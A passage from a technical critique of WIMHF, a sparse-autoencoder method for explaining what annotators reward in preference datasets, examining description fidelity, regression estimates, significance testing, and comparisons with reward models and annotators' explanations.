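GPT-5 writes each description from extreme examples, but the description then stands for every pair in which the feature is active. Movva, Peng and colleagues warn in the documentation for their earlier tool, *HypotheSAEs*, that using only the ten strongest texts can produce overly specific descriptions. They suggest sampling from the top 10% or 20% of positive activations instead. WIMHF makes a similar compromise by using the top 5%, but all five candidate descriptions are still based on strong activations. If a feature means something broader at moderate strength, all five may miss it.

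The fidelity check covers moderate activations, which makes it stricter than many others. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises crowdsourced evaluations for typically assessing only the inputs that activate a feature most, which makes the results unreliable. WIMHF samples from the whole range of non-zero activations, where an overly narrow description will tend to have lower fidelity, so the check can expose such a description but can't supply a better one.

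WIMHF never checks a feature's description against pairs in which the feature's activation is zero. In Community Alignment, the feature for sustainability is active in 13% of pairs, or 1,300 out of 10,000. Suppose its description fits 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 8,700, where the SAE kept different features because they were stronger. The feature would then be active in only a third of the pairs that the description fits, but the other 2,000 would not affect its fidelity.

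This matters when someone reads the list of features as a summary of the dataset. The "prevalence" that Movva and colleagues report for each feature is the share of pairs in which its activation is nonzero. The feature's description could fit a much larger share.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a feature's description predicts how strongly documents activate the feature. It sorts documents into bins by activation strength, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate the feature at all. A language model writes the description from ten documents drawn across the bins. The model then uses only that description to predict which bin each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bins. A description that also fits inactive documents should score lower.

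Another test is to generate new text from the description and see whether it activates the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* presents this as a complement to the standard procedure. For WIMHF, a language model could add a sentence about sustainability to one response in a pair, and the SAE could process the edited pair. If the feature's activation barely changed, the description would be too broad. Movva and colleagues don't report such a test.

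### Choosing and testing on the same pairs

Movva and colleagues use fidelity both to choose among the five candidates and to decide whether the winner is good enough. They collect 300 judgements for each candidate, keep the highest scorer and apply the significance test to it. They don't mention testing the winner on a fresh sample. The highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high, because a candidate can win partly by luck.

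Choosing the best of five candidates for each feature probably has little effect on how many features pass. The Bonferroni correction covers the 32 features but not the five candidates for each, and correcting for all 160 tests would raise the threshold only from 0.18 to about 0.21. The effect on the scores is larger. With 300 pairs, a fidelity near 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the five candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate the true fidelity by about 0.06 on average. The overstatement would be smaller if all five were scored on the same pairs, because their errors would tend to be correlated.

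Retesting only the winning candidates on 300 new pairs each would take 9,600 judgements per dataset, compared with the 48,000 already needed to score every candidate. According to the HypotheSAEs documentation, 40,000 judgements of restaurant reviews by GPT-5 mini cost $3.50. Pairs of chatbot responses are longer, but the retest should still cost only a few dollars.

### From the description to a claim about preferences

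WIMHF goes on to estimate how annotators responded to each feature, and readers see that estimate beside the description. The estimate comes from the activations, so it applies to the description only as far as the two agree. Unfortunately, correlation does not carry over reliably from one link to the next. If the description has fidelity $f$ and the feature has correlation $\rho$ with annotators' choices, with both positive, the description is certain to correlate positively with those choices only if

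$$f^2 + \rho^2 > 1.$$

For a feature with $\rho = 0.2$, the description is guaranteed to point the same way as the feature only if its fidelity is above 0.98. At lower fidelity, it usually will.

In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues dealt with this by testing the descriptions directly. A language model marked which held-out texts each description fitted, and they checked whether those marks predicted the outcome. They also found that descriptions with higher fidelity predicted outcomes better, which supports choosing candidates by fidelity. WIMHF directly tests descriptions this way only for a small set of features that it compares across datasets. The effects in its main lists come from activations.

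Features with similar descriptions can have opposite estimated effects, which a reader would not expect from the wording alone. Two Reddit features are described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations". At equal length, the estimated effect on a comment's chance of being chosen is +29 percentage points for the first and −10 for the second.

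*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of problem descriptive collision, where one explanation also fits unrelated features. It recommends testing descriptions on hard negatives, cases that look as though they should activate a feature but don't. For the Reddit features, that would mean checking whether each description can distinguish its own feature's pairs from the other's. Some of the overlap may also come from abbreviation. Movva and colleagues print one description as "does not emphasize technology-based solutions" in one table and "doesn't emphasize tech solutions" in another, so the tested descriptions may have been more distinct than the printed ones.

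### Negated and compound descriptions

Seven of the 31 descriptions for Community Alignment describe only what a response lacks, such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking" and "avoids economic or financial framing." Read literally, these would apply to most answers to most questions. But the food feature is active in only 7% of pairs, because it concerns pairs in which one response brings up food and the other does not.

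Negations are also awkward to read as preferences. The estimated effect of "doesn't emphasize community or social ties" is +20 percentage points, which sounds as though annotators value a lack of community. The same result is easier to understand as a 20-point penalty for responses that emphasize community. Reversing a feature's signs in both the encoder and the decoder leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, so which end counts as positive is arbitrary. Movva and colleagues could have let GPT-5 describe whichever end was easier to name and reversed the sign where necessary.

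Other descriptions combine several properties. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates explanations for SAE features, uses a quality filter that accepts a comma-separated list only if its items form one unified property. "Omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes" might not pass. If a response discussed data privacy but left out social justice and the environment, the judge would have to decide whether the description still applied.

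Descriptions that contrast two qualities cause a similar difficulty. Community Alignment annotators tended to reject responses that offer "cultural/spiritual reflections rather than concrete practical details". As with the sustainability advice and the missing outfit, we can't tell from the labels whether the reflections or the lack of practical details mattered.

### Descriptions as a starting point

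Movva and colleagues accept that a short description will rarely capture everything a feature responds to, so they call it a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations to clarify the pattern. For example, one LMArena feature is described as "refuses user's request", which could cover any refusal. When they read the pairs with the strongest activations, they found something more specific and more worrying, with one response correctly refusing a toxic request and the other often complying.

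This advice is practical because there are only 32 features. One person could read ten pairs for each, 320 in all, in a day or two. This would reveal many descriptions that are too narrow, and it would help with negations because the reader could see what the other response contained. The reader would also need to include some pairs with zero activation to find those that the description fits but the feature misses.

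## Estimating which features annotators reward

WIMHF first uses the labels in its third step. For each feature whose description passed the fidelity test, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting which of two outcomes occurs. They leave out tied pairs because a tie has no chosen response.

### One regression per feature

For feature $j$, the model is

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big),$$

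where $y = 1$ means that the annotator chose response A, $z_j$ is the feature's activation, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the word count of A minus that of B. Both $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a response's score built from one feature and its length. The intercept $\alpha$ measures any general leaning towards response A, and it should be close to zero because the order of the responses is random.

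The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the quantity of interest. It is easiest to read in terms of odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of the alternative. With the length difference held fixed, a one-standard-deviation rise in the activation multiplies the odds that the annotator chose A by $\exp(\beta_j)$. For the sustainability feature on Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues report an average coefficient of −0.28 across annotators. Since $\exp(-0.28) \approx 0.76$, a one-standard-deviation rise multiplies the odds by 0.76, which lowers a probability of 50% to 43%.

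Movva and colleagues write that the rise multiplies the "log-odds" by $\exp(\beta_j)$, but this must be a slip. The log-odds of an evenly matched pair are 0, and multiplying 0 by $\exp(\beta_j)$ still gives 0, so no feature could make either response in such a pair more likely to be preferred.

The coefficient $\gamma$ also controls for length. Annotators in many datasets favour longer answers, and features such as headings or worked examples tend to make answers longer. When Movva and colleagues omitted this control, features that were effectively measures of length showed up as preferences. The control assumes that a 50-word difference shifts the log-odds equally whether the answers have 20 and 70 words or 800 and 850.

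That assumption matters most for features about length. On the Tulu mixture, "provides a short, minimal response" has a large estimated penalty at equal length. But few pairs with that feature can have responses of equal length, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the model describes the effect of length correctly.

### The change in win rate

A standard deviation of activation means little to most readers, so Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They fit a second regression that uses only the sign of the activation. Let $D = 1$ if the feature is present in response A and $D = 0$ if it is present in response B, and leave out pairs where the activation is zero. Then

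$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j D + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big),$$

$$\Delta\text{win} = \text{average over pairs of } \big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)\big].$$

Markdown-style formatting (headings, lists and bold text) has a change in win rate of +19 points on LMArena. Suppose annotators choose the formatted response with probability $w$. Because the order is random, this holds whether it appears as A or as B. They therefore choose A with probability $w$ when A has the formatting and $1 - w$ when B has it, so

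$$w - (1 - w) = 0.19, \qquad w = 0.595.$$

The formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time and its rival 40.5%. The coefficient is the difference between the log-odds in the two cases. For two responses of equal length,

$$\beta_j = \ln\frac{0.595}{0.405} - \ln\frac{0.405}{0.595} \approx 0.77.$$

An effect of +19 points means that the formatted response's chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%, not 69%, while its rival's falls to 40.5%. By the same calculation, the effect of −31 points for refusals on LMArena corresponds to a 34.5% chance of winning for the refusing response and a coefficient of about −1.28.

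The change in win rate covers only pairs in which the feature is active, while the coefficient on $z_j$ also reflects how common the feature is. If all nonzero activations had the same size, a feature active in a share $q$ of pairs would have

$$\beta_j^{\text{per SD}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_j^{\text{sign}}\,\sqrt{q},$$

where $\beta_j^{\text{sign}}$ is the coefficient from the second regression. For sustainability this gives −0.26, close to the reported −0.28.

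| Feature | Change in win rate | Chance of winning with the feature | Coefficient on sign | Share of pairs | Implied coefficient per SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown-style formatting (LMArena) | +19 | 59.5% | 0.77 | 45% | 0.26 |
| Refuses the request (LMArena) | −31 | 34.5% | −1.28 | 16% | −0.26 |
| Emphasizes sustainability (Community Alignment) | −34 | 33% | −1.42 | 13% | −0.26 |

The three features have quite different effects where they occur, but nearly the same implied coefficient per standard deviation. Movva and colleagues rank features by this coefficient to pick out the most important ones, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. On PRISM, answering only "yes" has an effect of −32 points but occurs in only 3% of pairs. By the same approximation, it ranks slightly below declining to give personal opinions, which has an effect of −14 points and occurs in 20% of pairs.

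### Which effects count as significant

Movva and colleagues apply the same Bonferroni correction to these effects as to the fidelity scores. Across the seven datasets, 98 of 160 features remain significant after correction. The share ranges from 29 of 31 on Community Alignment to 7 of 22 on LMArena.

Much of this variation may come from the amount of data, since Community Alignment is the largest of the seven datasets. Six of its features change the win rate by 3 points or less, and at least four of those are significant, because only two features in the whole list are not. On LMArena, ten features have effects of 5 points or more, but at least three of them are not significant. A developer should therefore consider both the size of an effect and its significance.

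The p-values may also be too small. The usual formulas treat every pair as independent, but the same annotator often labels many pairs, and some Community Alignment annotators made 200 or more annotations. One person with a strong dislike of bullet points then counts as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. Movva and colleagues don't mention adjusting their main lists for this. Very strong effects would probably remain significant after an adjustment, but some of the 3-point effects might not.

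### Features tested one at a time

Each regression contains a single feature, so its coefficient also picks up the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. For modest effects, the coefficient of feature 1 tested alone is roughly

$$\beta_{\text{alone}} \approx \beta_1 + r\,\beta_2,$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the coefficients the two features would have in a joint regression and $r$ is the correlation between them. Suppose annotators don't mind talk of sustainability at all ($\beta_1 = 0$) but dislike answers that fail to name an outfit ($\beta_2 = -0.5$), and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. Sustainability tested alone would get a coefficient of −0.3, about what Movva and colleagues found.

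A joint regression can separate two features if enough pairs differ in one but not the other. Movva and colleagues ran joint regressions on five datasets, using the ten features with the largest coefficients in each. Of the 50 features, 47 were significant in one version and 43 in another that also controlled for length. These tests may have been more lenient than the individual ones, since eight of LMArena's ten features were significant jointly, but only seven of its 22 features had passed individually.

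Most of the strongest features help predict annotators' choices even after accounting for the others. But each published change in win rate comes from a separate regression, so adding the changes together would count shared effects more than once. For example, a response that has headings and also answers directly may not gain the full amount for each feature.

Joint regressions can adjust only for measured differences between responses. For example, if answers about sustainability also contained more mistakes, the SAE's features would probably not capture the mistakes. To find out whether annotators dislike sustainability itself, a researcher would have to change only the sustainability content, perhaps by adding a sentence about renting to the tuxedo answer and asking annotators to compare the two versions. WIMHF doesn't manipulate responses in this way.

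### The penalty for sustainability

On Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options is associated with a 34-point lower win rate. Movva and colleagues doubt that this is mainly because the annotators don't care about the environment, since 75% of them place themselves at the political centre or left.

The 75% figure is weak evidence on its own because it combines centrists with people on the left. Zhang and colleagues tabulate political orientation separately for each of the five countries, and people with the same label in India and France may hold different views about the environment. The analysis also covers only English conversations, so the annotators whose choices produced the −34 point figure may differ from the annotators as a whole.

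Besides the request for formal outfits, Movva and colleagues print two other examples. In one, a beginner asks for help building a website. The rejected response begins with the environmental impact of an online presence and recommends a web host that runs on renewable energy, while the chosen response starts with the site's purpose and audience. In this pair and the one about outfits, the rejected response puts a concern the user never raised ahead of the help they asked for. Movva and colleagues conclude that the penalty seems to arise because sustainability was not relevant to the prompts.

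This is plausible, because a model prompted to represent diverse values would sometimes bring up the environment regardless of the question. The same explanation fits another feature, answering with concrete suggestions without reframing the question as an ethical or systemic critique, which has a change in win rate of +36 points.

The third example fits less well because the rejected response does answer the user's question. The user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the response cites environmental concerns and lower emissions from commuting. Annotators may have found this explanation less convincing than the chosen response's point about wellbeing and work-life balance.

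Irrelevance also can't easily explain why the penalty varies with who is judging. Movva and colleagues tested whether each feature's coefficient differs between groups of annotators. The coefficient for sustainability differs by political orientation ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$) and by country ($p = 4.7 \times 10^{-4}$), though they don't report which groups disliked it more. If annotators had objected only to answers that strayed from the question, their politics should have made little difference. Most likely, irrelevance accounts for much of the penalty and the annotators' own values for some of it.

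### When a correlation is enough

Movva and colleagues respond to the problem of causation by pointing out that a feature "need not be causal" for a model to learn it. A reward model trained on Community Alignment may give a low score to any response that mentions sustainability, including an answer to someone asking how to heat a home with lower emissions. Developers can use the correlation, whatever its cause, to anticipate this kind of failure.

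The regression is less useful for deciding what to do about an unwanted preference, because when several features occur together, it can't determine which of them a model will learn. If a developer deleted every response about sustainability, the model might learn to avoid ethical considerations in general. Movva and colleagues suggest sampling responses to prevent the unwanted association. For sustainability, this would mean collecting pairs of responses to prompts where the subject is relevant, so that a model could learn when to bring it up.

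### Letting the effect depend on the prompt

A single coefficient can hide a preference that changes direction. Imagine that 5% of the pairs involving sustainability come from users who asked about the environment, and that the sustainable response wins 70% of those. If it wins 31% of the rest, its overall win rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.31 \approx 0.33,$$

which matches the published change of −34 points. Among users who asked about the environment, though, the change would be +40.

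*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (June 2026) offers two methods for finding such patterns. A researcher first names a covariate, which is a background variable such as the topic of a text. Both methods then use lasso, a form of regression that selects a few features by setting most coefficients to zero.

Interaction-lasso adds the product of each feature and the covariate to the regression, so a feature can have a different coefficient in each group. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, then gives small groups extra weight. It assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group.

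In tests on summaries of congressional bills with known differences planted in them, each method did better than ordinary lasso only in the situation it was designed for. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the generated hypotheses matched the planted differences. When the relevant topics were rare, demeaned-reweighted-lasso scored 0.73 and ordinary lasso 0.39. When effects reversed direction between two periods, interaction-lasso scored 0.60 and ordinary lasso 0.48.

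The sustainability example combines both difficulties, because the relevant prompts may be rare and the effect may reverse. Subtracting group averages would also achieve almost nothing in WIMHF. The order of responses is random within every type of prompt, so the average activation is already near zero and response A already wins about half the time. For preference pairs, the useful part of the approach is the interaction. With $t = 1$ for prompts about the environment and $t = 0$ for all others, the regression becomes

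$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta_j + \delta_j t)\, z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the extra effect of the feature on those prompts. Movva and colleagues already use this form to compare groups of annotators, so applying it to prompts would be a small step. A language model could label the prompts, and 32 features would add only 32 interaction terms. If there were too few relevant prompts, $\delta_j$ would be very uncertain, which would at least tell the developer that the dataset can't settle the question.

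The method adjusts only for covariates that the researcher supplies, and it doesn't establish that a correlation is causal. The evidence for it from real data is also thin. Four experts rated the hypotheses that only one of the methods had found in congressional speeches and classroom transcripts. They gave those from demeaned-reweighted-lasso an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for ordinary lasso.

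### Testing thousands of features at once

A developer looking for rare preferences might want to test far more than 32 features, but the Bonferroni correction becomes stricter with each one. It is also strict enough to cover the worst case of dependence between the tests. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) develops a less conservative approach for economists who analyse open-ended survey answers. He takes a ready-made SAE with thousands of features, records which are present in each answer, and tests them all.

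Carlson's procedure limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher picks $k$ in advance. Setting $k = 1$ gives the usual limit on the chance of any false discovery, while $k = 5$ allows up to four. To set the threshold, the procedure multiplies each observation's contribution to the estimates by a random number, sums the products for each feature, and records the $k$-th largest sum. Repeating this many times shows how large the $k$-th largest sum tends to be by chance. Each observation gets the same random number for all features, which preserves the correlations between them. Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even when features greatly outnumber observations, provided $k$ is small, and extends it to regression coefficients with control variables.

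A reanalysis of 758 survey answers about inflation used 5,420 features. A Bonferroni correction gave 97 discoveries, while Carlson's procedure gave 106 with $k = 1$ and 162 with $k = 5$. In a second experiment with 673 answers, Bonferroni and $k = 1$ each found three effects, while $k = 5$ found 17. Most of the gain therefore comes from tolerating a few false discoveries.

The gain would be modest for WIMHF's default of 32 features. If the tests were independent, tolerating one false discovery would raise the p-value threshold from 0.0016 to about 0.011. This might add a few weak preferences to the LMArena list and could hardly change the Community Alignment list, where nearly every feature already passes. Carlson's method also produces confidence intervals that hold for many features at once. WIMHF's main lists give no intervals, and adding these would be useful because the largest of many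 estimates tend to be too large.

The method would matter more for a small, specialised dataset, such as a few hundred pairs labelled by doctors. That may be too little data to train an SAE, but a developer could use a ready-made one and test thousands of features. A ready-made SAE also meets Carlson's requirement that the features come from a source independent of the data under test. WIMHF's own SAE meets this requirement only in part, because it is trained on the same responses, though not on their labels. Training the SAE on one part of the data and running the regressions on another would meet it fully.

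Better tests would reduce chance findings but not remove confounding. Several of Carlson's results have a causal interpretation because the original researchers randomly assigned people to read different material or to use ChatGPT. In preference data, only the order of the two responses is random.

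## How well the features account for annotators' choices and reasons

Many features predict annotators' choices when tested one at a time, but these tests don't show how well the features together account for those choices, or whether annotators would recognise the features as their reasons. Movva and colleagues therefore compare the features with annotators' choices, explanations that some annotators wrote, and the opinions of three outside researchers.

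### Predicting the choices

For each dataset, one logistic regression predicts the annotators' choices from all the feature activations together. Its AUC is compared with those of two predictors that people can't interpret: a logistic regression on the full 1,536-number embedding difference, and a reward model made by finetuning Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on preference pairs.

| Dataset | SAE features | Embedding difference | Reward model | SAE's share of the reward model's gain |
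|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The last column divides one gain over chance by another:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{SAE}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reward model}} - 0.5}.$$

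The paper's main result is that the features achieve, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The ratio ranges from 30% to 93% across the five datasets, so the average doesn't describe any of them especially well. On HH-RLHF, the features achieve less than half of the reward model's improvement.

A high share can also come from a weak reward model. The features predict choices better on Reddit than on LMArena, yet LMArena has the higher share because the reward model scores lowest there. If a stronger model reached 0.80 on LMArena, the share would fall from 93% to 67% even with the same features.

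Movva and colleagues tried to make the reward model a fair comparison by searching over learning rates and other training settings. They also tested a model with eight billion parameters, which generally did no better. On Community Alignment, it picked the response annotators preferred in 68.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 68.6% for the smaller model. But both models are small by current standards, and a better predictor could only lower the shares.

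The choice of AUC also makes the features look closer to the reward model than some other measures would. Suppose that the predictor's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether the annotator chose A or B, and that each outcome is equally common. An AUC then implies a distance $d$ between the two averages, in standard deviations, and a share $R^2$ of the variance in choices that the scores explain:

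$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}), \qquad R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On Community Alignment, the features would explain about 11% of the variance and the reward model about 21%, a share of one half instead of 70%. On HH-RLHF the share would drop from 30% to about 10%, and the mean over the five datasets from 67% to about 50%.

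### Where the signal is lost

On average, the reward model's AUC is about 0.09 higher than the features'. The embedding difference has an AUC about 0.06 below the reward model's and only 0.03 above the features', so most of the loss occurs before the SAE is applied.

The SAE's part of the loss is 0.003 on PRISM, 0.053 on Reddit and 0.060 on HH-RLHF. Larger dictionaries did not raise the average AUC, so the limit of about four active features per pair may contribute more to the loss than dictionary size does. A difference too small to rank in the top four can still affect an annotator's choice, but the SAE sets it to zero.

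On HH-RLHF, part of the problem is probably that the features ignore the prompt. The regression gives refusals a single coefficient, even though refusing is right when the user asks for help with a crime and wrong when they ask for a recipe. Movva and colleagues tested this by adding interaction terms between the prompt's embedding and the responses' embeddings. The AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. They suggest that correctness specific to the prompt may account for some of the remaining gap.

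The features may also matter in combination, which a simple logistic regression cannot capture. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) predicted PRISM ratings from features they defined by hand and from which model wrote each response. Replacing a linear model of pairs with gradient boosting, which can learn combinations, raised accuracy by only 0.76 percentage points. If WIMHF's features behave similarly, a more flexible model would close little of the gap.

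### The scores measure activations, not descriptions

Like the estimated effects of single features, these AUCs are computed from the activations, so replacing every description with a random phrase wouldn't change them. They show that the SAE keeps much of the information that predicts choices, but not how much of that information a person could learn by reading the descriptions. Movva and colleagues also don't make clear whether this regression omits the features whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. LMArena has ten such features.

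The descriptions could predict choices much less well than the activations do. If each description had a fidelity of 0.5, each feature's correlation with choices would halve, and the mean AUC would fall from 0.67 to about 0.59. This estimate assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that an LLM judge's marks add no information about the choice beyond what the activations provide. The true figure might be higher, because a description can fit pairs in which the SAE set the activation to zero.

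A direct test would fit the same regression to an LLM judge's marks, much as HypotheSAEs does. With 32 descriptions and 10,000 pairs, this would require 320,000 judgements. Movva and colleagues made about 600,000 such judgements to compare 12 descriptions across five datasets, so the test would have been feasible.

### Matching annotators' own explanations

A choice generally doesn't show which of the many differences between the options mattered, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words*. Annotators' explanations in Community Alignment offer some independent evidence of what mattered, since WIMHF never uses them.

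Movva and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs with explanations. For each pair, they gave GPT-5 the explanation and descriptions of the pair's four most active features, then asked it to judge whether the annotator had mentioned any of the four as relevant to the choice. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

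The 33.3% baseline is high, so some of the active features' 60.4% match rate must also come from loose or accidental matches. If each feature matched independently, an active feature would match about 21% of explanations and an inactive one about 10%. The active features matched about 41% of the explanations that random features would have missed.

The judge was instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who wrote "I really liked the discussion of AI" would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". This is reasonable for testing whether a feature concerns the right subject, but it means the match rate is no evidence that WIMHF has correctly identified what annotators like and dislike.

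The comparison with inactive features is also a fairly weak test. Active features describe how the two responses differ, and an annotator explaining a choice will naturally mention something about the responses. Features that are often active may also have broader descriptions, such as giving "concrete, practical suggestions", which fit many explanations. A stricter baseline would compare the active features from one pair with the explanation for another, so that common features appeared equally often on both sides of the comparison.

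Movva and colleagues give examples of what counts as a match. One annotator preferred a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, which matched the feature for itemised lists. Another chose an outline for a 20-minute film because it was the most structured. The most active feature in that case was about time management, and the judge correctly found no match. The feature described the response accurately, since the outline gave a length in minutes for every scene, but that wasn't why the annotator chose it.

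Some mismatches between the features and annotators' explanations come from how the data was collected. Community Alignment annotators saw four responses, so an explanation may compare the winner with a response that isn't in the pair. For example, one annotator preferred a response because it covered the widest range of content of the four.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Chen and colleagues studied how well people's stated preferences match their ratings. PRISM annotators first rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held several conversations with chatbots and scored up to four responses to each opening message from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 annotators and 29,347 responses, and compares only responses to the same message.

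Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each response. Seven stood in for attributes in the survey, as when the number of cautionary phrases stood in for safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, had no counterpart in the survey but explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the first seven. For example, each standard deviation increase in refusal language was associated with a rating 2.1 points lower, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

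Annotators who said that an attribute mattered more to them did not, on average, give clearly more weight to its stand-in (0.09 rating points more, with a standard error of 0.08). This may not mean that people don't know what they want, because Chen and colleagues found a different result when they measured each attribute by averaging other annotators' judgements of each chatbot on it. By that measure, people who prioritised an attribute favoured the chatbots that others considered strong on it, by 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong attributes.

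Annotators perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. The reasons they gave for individual choices were closely related to how well they thought the response did on the attribute they named, and only weakly related to measured features. People may therefore know which qualities they value without knowing which features of a text give them the impression of those qualities.

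Annotators' explanations may not identify what influenced their choices, which limits what the matching test can show. An annotator swayed by a bulleted list might explain the choice by writing "it was more helpful". The judge would find no match with the feature for lists, even though the feature had correctly identified the influence. An explanation that praises "helpful and practical tips" matches a feature for practical suggestions partly because both describe an overall impression, and neither establishes what in the text produced it.

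Annotators' concrete comments predicted how much weight they gave length better than their abstract priorities did. Annotators who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities did not predict this weight. Community Alignment's explanations are also free text, and many mention something specific, such as a list format, so they are probably better evidence than a survey of general values would be.

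The study's measures limit what it can establish. Its stand-ins were often poor, and those for factuality, helpfulness and safety had almost no relation to how annotators perceived those qualities. The averages from other annotators describe a whole chatbot rather than a particular response, and chatbots that do well on one attribute tend to do well on all of them. The rules for detecting requests found only about a fifth of those that a human coder identified.

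### What outside researchers thought of the features

For the last check, Movva and colleagues had three machine learning researchers who were not authors of the paper rate the 47 features that had stayed significant in the joint regressions, which covered PKU-SafeRLHF in place of PRISM. For each feature, the researchers answered yes or no to whether it helped them understand what people prefer and whether they could easily decide if a response contained it.

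By the median of the three answers, all 47 features were interpretable and 41 (87%) were helpful. The proportion judged helpful was similar across the datasets, ranging from 8 of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF to 9 of 10 on Community Alignment and HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues describe this as a basic "sniff test", which seems about right. The researchers rated only the strongest features and did not compare them with features from another method. Taking the median of three ratings also raises the figure, because two yeses are enough. Raters who independently said yes 78% of the time, regardless of the feature, would give a median of yes for about 87% of features. Adding some false findings, perhaps real features with the direction of their effects reversed, would have shown whether the researchers could tell useful results from merely plausible ones.

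To judge interpretability, the researchers said whether they thought they could apply a description, but they did not have to apply it to any responses. A clear description can still summarize its feature poorly, so the fidelity scores are better evidence of how well the descriptions match the features.

### How much of a preference can be put into words

Even a perfect list of descriptions might miss some of what a reward model learns, because people may agree on what is good without being able to say why. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this on 42 prediction tasks. The tasks use texts written by people and include predicting which short stories get upvotes, which papers a conference accepts and which code changes a project adopts.

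For each task, they searched for criteria with four discovery methods, including HypotheSAEs, and pooled the results. They turned the criteria into computer programs or written instructions for an LLM judge. One model predicted the outcome from the scores on these criteria, and a second was trained on both the scores and the text. They calculated the share of preference that the criteria capture with the same formula as in the table above. Their criteria have to predict the outcome when applied as written instructions or programs, whereas WIMHF's predictor uses activations.

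The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Results varied more across individual tasks, and some mathematics and coding tasks had gaps of over 25%.

More criteria would probably not have closed these gaps. For upvotes on short stories, raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 increased the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend levelled off at 0.668. The model trained on the text scored 0.79. To estimate what further searching could add, Spangher and colleagues used a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

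$$\text{value of undiscovered criteria} \approx G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu},$$

where $G$ is the improvement from the last round of searching and $\mu$ is the share of criteria proposed in that round that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add about 0.001. The estimate assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. When Spangher and colleagues cut seven searches short at 30 points in total, the later improvement stayed within the estimate every time.

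Better prompts, stronger judges and different ways of combining the criteria also failed to close the gaps. A harder objection is that the model trained on the text may pick up cues unrelated to quality, such as when a story was posted. Correcting for up to 70 suspicious variables lowered its score on short stories by 0.05, and the score was projected to level off at 0.73 with further corrections. At that level, the criteria would capture about 73% of the predictable preference, compared with 57% before the correction. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many such cues the researchers find.

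Two people who read texts with large gaps most often noticed clear writing, an unexpected twist or novelty. Novelty is especially hard to judge from a single text because it depends on what else people have written. Similarly, an annotator of preference data might reject a response for using a phrase they have seen in dozens of chatbot answers, and nothing in the pair of responses would show why.

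Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gaps consist of tacit knowledge, since they have ruled out only some other explanations. Their results also don't transfer directly to pairs of chatbot responses. But they used far more criteria than WIMHF does and combined them with a finetuned language model, so it would be surprising if WIMHF's 32 short descriptions and logistic regression captured a larger share of similar preferences.

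### Labels without a settled preference

Both WIMHF and a reward model learn from labels that may not reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same annotator had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

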